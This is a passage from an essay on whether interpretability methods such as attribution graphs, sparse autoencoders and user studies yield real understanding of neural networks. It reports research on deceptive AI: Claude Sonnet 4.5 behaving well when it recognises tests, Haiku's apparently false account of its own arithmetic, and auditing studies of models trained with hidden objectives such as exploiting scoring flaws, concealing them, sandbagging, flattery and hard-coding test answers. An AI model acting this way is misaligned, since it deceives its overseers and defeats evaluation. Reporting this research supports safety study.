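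The graph describes the corrected copy, so the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Memorising "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair would not by itself explain these results.

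A graph can also show researchers that their expectations were wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a different line ending in "habit". But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They don't know whether the model didn't plan ahead in the rest or the transcoder failed to capture the plan.

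### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Features are easier to examine in addition than in poetry, because researchers can plot when each feature is active over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95, and the graph shows several calculations happening in parallel.

1. One path deals with size. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
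2. Another deals with the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5.
3. The paths combine. Of all the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

Another path works at intermediate precision, and features for sums ending in 95 appear late in the calculation. Ameisen and colleagues call the features for pairs of digits such as 6 and 9 lookup-table features, because the model seems to have memorised the sums of single digits, as many people do.

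They also explain why the model needs a step like this. Suppose a single unit could detect that two digits add up to 5. Its input would be the sum of an amount p that depends on the first digit and an amount q that depends on the second. For any such amounts,

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the unit is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both brackets on the left are positive. At least one bracket on the right must then be positive, so the unit is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. This applies to both the original model's hidden units and the features that replace them. This is a reason to expect an intermediate step in the original, although it doesn't show what that step is.

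The interventions largely fitted the graph. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 weakened everything on the last-digit path but left the features for size mostly unchanged. The model then confidently answered 98, as if it had computed the last digit from 9 plus 9. Suppressing the features for the 9 should likewise have produced 92, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. When they suppressed the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, the model's predictions spread over a range of about five numbers, as expected if it still represented roughly how large the sum was.

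Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. The researchers found the same features active as before, so this description appears to be false. They suggest that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process.

The answer of 98 doesn't settle this by itself, because someone who carries the 1 and mistakes the 6 for a 9 will also get 98. The better evidence is that the features for size stayed active when the researchers suppressed the last digit. In the method taught at school, a person can't work out the tens without knowing whether there is a 1 to carry.

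Haiku's explanation, that it adds by carrying, has perfect fidelity but little mechanistic faithfulness. Carrying gives the right answer to every sum, and Haiku got all 10,000 right, so someone who believed the explanation could predict every answer but would be wrong about how the model reached it.

The account with parallel paths also helps explain cases outside arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in some academic references, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. Someone who understood only how the model did sums on request would be unlikely to think of looking at references, but once she knew the feature was active there, she could work out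 what the replacement should change.

Ameisen and colleagues report two other accounts of arithmetic in language models: Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics" in the hidden units, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found a version of the Clock. Ameisen and colleagues think all three accounts, including their own, are broadly compatible. But they acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation, and that some of the less important ones may be artefacts. As with modular addition, other accounts might pass the same tests.

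### Omissions, approximations and possible false steps

An attribution graph differs from the original model in several ways, and some matter more than others to someone who thinks understanding requires truth.

| Part of the method | Kind of departure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Features in place of hidden units | Approximation of the outputs, possibly false about the steps | The features may reach similar outputs in a different way |
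| Error terms | Omission | Nobody can tell what they represent or what produced them |
| Fixed attention patterns | Omission | The graph doesn't show why information moved between tokens |
| Showing only active features | Omission | A feature may matter because something suppressed it |
| Removing minor parts | Omission | Many small influences may add up |
| Groups and labels | Approximation | A label may be too broad or simply wrong |
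| Features that act on many layers | Possibly a false step | The graph may skip stages the model goes through |

Most of these are omissions, but an omission can remove what a person wants to know. Given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose answer B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature for the correct option had made it say "B", but not how the model had recognised the correct option, because that depended on attention. In another case, Haiku refused a request for malicious software that someone had disguised with odd spelling and capital letters. Nearly everything in the graph for the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

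Suppressed features cause a subtler problem, because a graph of the model's answer normally leaves out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default when someone asks it a question. If the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them, which lets Haiku answer. The researchers found the suppressed features by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

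Wrong labels put falsehoods into the account. Before they plotted the addition features, Ameisen and colleagues had only examples of text in which each feature was active. From these, they mistook the feature for 6 and 9 for a feature for any sum ending in 5, so they would have expected it to be active for 27 + 58 too. They could correct the mistake because they could test every sum. They point out that dozens of features for different kinds of refusal, for which no such complete test exists, must be much harder to tell apart.

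The last row of the table is the closest example to the helpful falsehood that non-factivists need. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model should output "Denmark". When the researchers used a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. It also hid a stage in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model goes through these stages, the shorter graph is unfaithful to it.

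The shorter graph is easier to follow, but whether it contains a falsehood depends on how a person reads its arrows. If she takes an arrow to mean that one feature acts directly on another, she will wrongly expect that suppressing the Copenhagen features halfway through the model would make no difference. Her belief can be true if she instead takes it to mean that one feature affects another, perhaps through stages that the graph leaves out. The false reading therefore fails the parity condition, because correcting it improves her understanding and keeps the graph just as simple.

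### How much the interventions prove

The case studies are the most persuasive evidence for the method, but the interventions behind them are a weaker test than they appear. Ameisen and colleagues explain that their way of changing a feature almost guarantees that its direct effects on other features will match the graph, so only the indirect effects test it. They often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the layer where the intervention had the greatest effect. They also kept attention patterns fixed, so the tests can't reveal errors in the graph that arise because attention would have changed. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to effects on the model's actual output.

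Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph showed. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. They then made the same change to the corrected copy and to the original model. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1. After several more layers, the changes differed much more, especially in size. The researchers conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

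The evidence is therefore good for short chains of a few large groups of features, such as the one from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but much weaker for the thousands of individual arrows in a full graph.

### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might behave quite differently on unfamiliar text. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) had already found this problem with simpler methods in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained transformers on tasks with precise rules, such as completing computer code and handling nested brackets, where "([ ])" is correct and "([ )]" isn't. They then simplified the networks' activations, for instance by sorting them into clusters or by keeping only the few directions in which the activations varied most. Finally,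 they compared the simplified versions with the originals, both on familiar kinds of input and on kinds absent from their training data.

The simplified versions were consistently less faithful on the new kinds of input. In some cases the original network had learned the general rule and the simplified version failed to apply it. In others the simplified version did better than the original. The second failure may be more dangerous, because someone who studied the simplified version would think the network had learned a rule when it hadn't.

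The designers of the bank's network meant it to mislead people, but nobody designed the failures that Friedman and colleagues found. A simplification may discard something that is unimportant on one set of inputs but that the network relies on for another.

A defender of circuit tracing can fairly reply that each graph describes only one prompt and is not meant to cover new ones. The error terms also show when the features have failed to capture an unusual prompt, as they did with the disguised request for malicious software, whereas an ordinary proxy gives no such warning. But this reply does not support claims about many prompts, such as "Haiku adds by combining rough size with the last digit." The researchers can support that claim for sums of two-digit numbers because they examined the features over all 10,000. They have no comparable evidence for their account of how Haiku plans a poem.

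### Readable features in random networks

Another worry is that people may find readable features in a network whether or not it has learned anything. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they break up the activations at one point in a network into features, while a transcoder imitates what a layer does to its input. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights, which can't do anything useful.

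Researchers often use another language model to score how readable features are. The model is given passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of what the feature responds to. It then uses that description to judge whether the words marked in further passages are the ones the feature responds to. Heap and colleagues did this for 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, but in the smallest, features from the trained version scored noticeably better.

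A control experiment suggests why. Even in a random network, the word "the" normally starts out as the same list of numbers every time it appears, so a feature that detects it is easy to learn. Heap and colleagues instead gave each occurrence of a word a new random list, and the descriptions were then hardly better than guesses. So a readable feature may reflect a pattern in the text that the network has only passed on.

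Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores for readability don't show that sparse autoencoders have found anything of interest in a trained model. They don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing. In the trained models they studied, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while in the random models most features continued to respond to one word or a few. They also point out that a random network does perform a simple computation, and that the features may describe it correctly. Researchers are still studying whether the technique beats random baselines, which is the question in the subtitle of a February 2026 paper, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

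This result is a serious problem for anyone who treats a readable label as evidence of a mechanism, but less of one for the best results in circuit tracing. A random network can have a feature for the word "Texas", but replacing it with one for California would not produce "Sacramento", because the network has no information about capitals. Heap and colleagues give us reason to discount the automated scores that Ameisen and colleagues used to compare their transcoders, but interventions such as replacing a feature are separate evidence.

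### The engineer's three conditions

Attribution graphs only partly meet the three conditions that let the crane engineer rely on a false model. The engineer knows where the model applies and how large its error is, and the model includes the factors that make a difference.

Researchers know something about when these graphs work. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to measure exactly. They also know several situations in which a graph is likely to fail, such as when the important computation happens in attention. But the engineer can tell whether her model applies before she lifts the load, while a researcher usually has to draw the graph first and see whether it makes sense, which is a risky test because a false account can make sense too.

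Researchers know that the features' estimates have an error of 21.7 per cent, but nobody can convert that figure into the chance that a particular claim about Haiku is wrong. Nor can anyone use it to correct a claim such as "Dallas activates Texas", in the way an engineer can correct her answer once she knows the error.

Interventions help most with the third condition. They can show that the features in a graph affect the output, but not that the omitted features have no effect. The method is therefore much better at supporting claims that a mechanism exists than claims that no other mechanism is involved. Lindsey and colleagues accept this when they discuss whether the method could show that a model is safe. They say that looking for a dangerous mechanism and finding none would be only very modest evidence that there wasn't one.

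The engineer can use her better theory to work out the error in advance. Researchers have a perfect standard in the original model, and can check a graph against it for each prompt they try, but those checks don't show how large the error will be on the next prompt.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Doubts like these have led one of the leading groups to change its aims. Neel Nanda, who led the original work on modular addition, runs a team at Google DeepMind that spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. He has worked with Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues to replicate and extend circuit tracing. In late 2025 his team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It planned to choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, concrete tests meant to stand in for the final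 goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up Nanda's view as being that the most ambitious vision for the field "is probably dead".

The team's main reason is that it couldn't tell whether it was making progress. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers had made their sparse autoencoders more accurate without knowing what the improvement meant. Zero error was unrealistic, and nobody could say how small the error had to be for the features to be good enough for a given purpose. The researchers learned more when they made predictions that could fail. For example, they expected a classifier built from readable features to handle new kinds of data better than an ordinary one, but it mostly didn't. They still think the features are useful for discovering things researchers weren't looking for.

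*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) takes its example of good practice from Anthropic. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of harmful behaviour fell to zero, but the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. The researchers identified a pattern of activations associated with recognising a test and subtracted it while the model was running. The rate then rose to about 8 per cent. Nanda stresses that this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

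The researchers learned why the score was so low without needing an account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests or how that affects its behaviour. This assumes that subtracting the pattern didn't cause bad behaviour in some other way. They gained explanatory understanding of one result, in the form of a short truth about what made a difference to it. That truth doesn't depend on a false model, and it adds only a little to objectual understanding of the network.

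Critics of the change disagree about what is wrong with it. One commenter on the announcement argued that important discoveries come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be useful for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability said that the old programme's failure was entirely foreseeable. The essay *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to keeping the field's tools but judging them by whether a chosen measure improves.

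This last objection resembles the one that Ptolemy's astronomy raises for de Regt, since a team that looks only at success may never find out that it is mistaken about the mechanism. But the Google DeepMind team has a fair answer, since Friedman and Heap and their colleagues found that low error and readable labels can also accompany a mistaken idea. A varied set of tasks that includes new kinds of input is at least harder to pass by accident. In its announcement, the team argues only that more researchers should now work on something other than the older aim of reverse-engineering, not that reverse-engineering is useless or could never succeed.

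## Tests of whether people understand a network better

Low error and successful interventions show that an account matches a network closely, but the account can still be useless to the person who reads it. Understanding is something a person has, so to test for it, researchers have to give someone the account and see what she can then do that she couldn't do before.

### What the tasks measure

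Researchers mostly use four kinds of task. They ask people to predict a network's output for a new input, predict its output after a stated change to the input or the network, spot the network's errors, or find and repair a fault. The table lists changes to the input and changes to the network separately because they test different things.

| Task | Question for the dermatologist | What success is evidence of |
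|---|---|---|
| Predict the output for a new input | What label will this picture get? | Functional understanding |
| Predict the output after a change to the input | Would the label change if the ruler weren't there? | Explanatory understanding of that label |
| Predict the output after a change inside the network | Would the label change if these units had no effect? | Objectual understanding of the network |
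| Detect an error | Is this label wrong? | Perhaps only knowledge of moles |
| Find or repair a fault | Why does the network keep mislabelling pictures from one clinic? | Explanatory understanding, or objectual if the fault is traced to the network's steps |

"Functional" here means, as in Páez, knowing how outputs relate to inputs. Only the third task could distinguish someone who knows how network A works from someone who knows only that it multiplies.

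Repairing a fault in a network often doesn't test whether someone understands its mechanism. Developers could stop a network from relying on snow to identify wolves by training it on more pictures of wolves on grass, without knowing which units respond to snow. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes a test of whether explanations from two systems that answer questions about pictures would help users discover that the systems had received only greyscale versions. A user who discovered this could explain many of the systems' mistakes without knowing anything about their units.

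An example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) shows why researchers test whether people can use an explanation to predict a model's answers to changed inputs, and not just whether the explanation sounds right. A language model says that dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals do. A user would infer that the model will also say that starfish swim. If it says they don't, the explanation has misled her about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

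A score on any of these tasks means little without a comparison. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines an explanation's utility as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

and defines debugging utility in the same way, with errors fixed in place of correct predictions. The subtraction matters because people can often predict an accurate network just by working out the right answer themselves.

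### Seeing inside a simple model

The largest of the earlier studies used models far simpler than a neural network. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only the predicted price. The two-feature and eight-feature models predicted the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

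The first experiment had 1,250 participants. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately. The published test statistic implies that their average error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower than the other groups', a large effect.

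People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model's output, even worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the second experiment. The eight weights were a complete and true account of the model, and anyone with a pen and enough patience could have used them to calculate the exact prediction. The result suggests that an account has to be very short before people will use it in their heads.

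The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who saw the model's weights made their own estimates closer to this bad prediction than people who didn't, even though seeing the weight on bathrooms could have helped them notice the mistake. The difference was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and a little over 0.3 in the second and fourth. There was no difference in the third, in which people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, the difference largely disappeared when the researchers told people that the apartment was unusual.

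The researchers suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd layout. They also noticed that people who did not see the weights seemed to assume, wrongly, that the model would take the layout into account. These people therefore guessed that its prediction would be lower than it was, which may have pulled their own estimates down towards a sensible price. If so, a false belief about the model helped them correct its error. Detecting a model's errors is useful, but it is a poor measure of whether someone understands the model.

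These experiments compared a true account with no account, so they can't show whether a false account would have worked as well. To find that out, we need studies of explanations that simplify a network.

### Predicting a real network

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The explanations included LIME's weighted sums, if-then rules, and a "prototype" method that showed the known case most similar to the new one.

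The students predicted the same outputs twice, first without explanations and then after seeing them. In one version of the test, they studied examples with explanations and then predicted the outputs for different inputs. In the other, they saw an input with its explanation and predicted the output for a changed version of that input. Hase and Bansal also made sure that the networks were wrong half the time, so that students could not do well just by giving the correct answers to the task.

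From 2,166 responses, Hase and Bansal found only two clear improvements. LIME raised accuracy on the income task by 11.25 percentage points, from an average of about 71 per cent, with a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way. Prototypes raised accuracy on changed inputs by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point. They made 20 comparisons, and on average one in 20 will look significant by chance, so even these two improvements are tentative.

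In one case where the explanations failed, a network classified a review as positive when it called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events". The researchers changed three words in the review, including "bittersweet" to "teary", and the classification became negative. LIME had given all three words tiny weights, so nobody could have predicted this from its explanation. The rule was only that "bittersweet" was enough for a positive classification, so students couldn't use it to predict the result for a review without that word. Across all the methods, 7 of 13 answers were right.

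A larger experiment tested heatmaps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's label. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and assigned about 30 to each condition. Participants studied five pictures with the network's labels, with or without heatmaps, and then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without help. They did this three times. The researchers measured utility as a ratio, where 1 means the heatmaps made no difference.

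| Task | Correct in the last session without heatmaps | With the most useful heatmaps | Utility over all sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolves and huskies | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 86.3% | 1.13 |
| Two species of fox | 58.8% | 58.2% | 1.00 |

In the first task, the network relied on the background, as in Fleisher's example, and a heatmap makes that easy to see. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues think this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image the network uses but not what it detects in them. If two species have similar ears, a heatmap may correctly show that the ears matter but leave out what people need to know, which is what about the ears matters.

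They also compared each method's usefulness with a standard measure of faithfulness, how far the network's score falls when someone removes the highlighted parts of the picture. The two were uncorrelated or even slightly negatively correlated. This doesn't show, as a non-factivist might hope, that a false account of a mechanism is as good as a true one. The measure depends only on inputs and outputs, so it doesn't measure faithfulness to the mechanism. People can also learn something true and useful from a heatmap that scores badly, such as that the snow matters.

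### Feeling that one understands

People's ratings of an explanation may not show whether it helped them understand the network. Hase and Bansal had students rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output. They found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate predictions of the network's outputs. An explanation that combined four methods was among the highest rated, but it did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

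Psychologists call it the "illusion of explanatory depth" when people overestimate how well they understand something. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for this illusion in 40 people they observed directly and 107 online workers. The participants tried to work out how a whole model behaved from SHAP explanations of its individual decisions. They became less confident that they understood the model once the researchers examined their understanding. People can also underestimate how much an explanation has helped them. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that explanations that reveal a model's internals have improved people's test results without making them feel they understood much more.

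Language models make the problem worse because they can produce fluent explanations of their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to one question, with or without its explanation, and then predicted its answer to a related question.

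| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (out of 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Accuracy rose by 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance, while confidence rose by more than a point. Hong and Roth also read the volunteers' reasons. An explanation helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 applied again. For instance, one explanation included the fact that some American pupils qualify for free school lunches, and a volunteer used this to predict whether GPT-4 would answer that lunch was guaranteed. In other cases, a persuasive detail led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would answer that police officers were in danger.

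Some researchers use AI systems in place of volunteers, which is cheaper. When Hong and Roth did so, the explanations seemed far more useful, raising accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker AI judge and 15 for a stronger one. But an AI judge agreed with the human volunteers on only about 60 per cent of predictions, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also used AI judges, found that explanations from language models trained to explain their own behaviour helped weak judges but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations included specific, confident claims about what would change the models' behaviour, and many of these were wrong. Someone who could already predict a model fairly well would have the most accuracy to lose by believing them. It is not yet known whether people react in the same way.

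### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing exercises are closer to the work that interpretability researchers hope to do. One group trains a language model to have a hidden objective or habit, and other people, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise in 2025. Their model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how it was scored during training, and they had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* reports that three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

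An objective can account for many otherwise puzzling answers, so a team that finds one has gained some explanatory understanding of the model. But we can't tell from the number of successful teams how much they relied on tools for examining the model's internals, since a team may find an objective by talking to the model and noticing what its odd answers have in common. However, in another exercise from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

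Four teams are too few to measure how much each tool contributes, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They built 56 versions of a language model with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

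The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent, though it used no information from inside the model. With this tool, a second AI system wrote many varied openings for a piece of text, and the agent read how the model continued them.

Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less, and their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had then received the milder of two kinds of training against confessing. For models with the stronger kind, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

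In one case, a sparse autoencoder made a large difference. A model had a hidden tendency to criticise laws regulating AI, and the agent found it in only 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. With the autoencoder, the agent succeeded in 8, because features for AI regulation and criticism of government showed it what to ask about. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two of the tools that used only the model's outputs.

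In another case, the agent had the evidence but couldn't use it. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent responded by asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. It is much like the gap between having an account and understanding it.

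A skilled human team, or a more capable agent, might have made the connection. The researchers had also deliberately trained each model to have one narrow habit, which may be easier to detect than a problem that emerges during ordinary training. Internal tools may therefore still help auditors, but these results show that auditors can often succeed without them. A successful audit is thus weak evidence that anyone has understood a mechanism, since an agent can correctly report that a model favours Russia without knowing anything about how the model does so.

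### Testing people on a network's internal steps

Few studies have given people an account of a network's internal steps and then tested what they learned. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It describes a tool that lets beginners copy activations from a language model's run on one prompt into its run on another. This shows them which layers matter when, for example, the model completes a sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The study compared 32 people who used this tool with 29 who used an existing teaching tool. Of those using the new tool, 21 wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 in the other group, and they found the work less mentally demanding. But the test of what participants had learned was inconclusive.

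Other studies have mostly measured whether people find a tool pleasant or convenient. *ConceptViz* (2025) evaluated a tool for exploring a language model's features with 12 computer science students, three of whom had research experience in explaining AI. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) tested a tool that presents analyses of a language model's parts in simpler terms, but acknowledges that its user study collected only subjective ratings after short sessions. Hase and Bansal found that ratings predicted performance poorly, so these results are weak evidence about understanding.

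Expertise may matter a great deal in these tests. Colin and colleagues could test a method for about $50 per task because their participants needed no training, but they point out that the best explanation for a novice may not be the best for an expert. Attribution graphs are meant for specialists, who might learn much more from them than laypeople would, or might be better at persuading themselves that the graphs make sense.

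None of these studies tests the parity condition, but a fairly simple experiment could. Researchers could teach one group that network A squares each input separately, teach a second group its real steps, and tell a third only that it squares the sum and does something else as well. They could then ask everyone what the network would output if a particular unit broke. If the first group did as well as the others, the false step would meet the condition. That seems very unlikely for network A, because its true account is just as short as the false one. The experiment would be more informative with a network whose true account is too long for anyone to use, as long as researchers could still run the network to check the answers.
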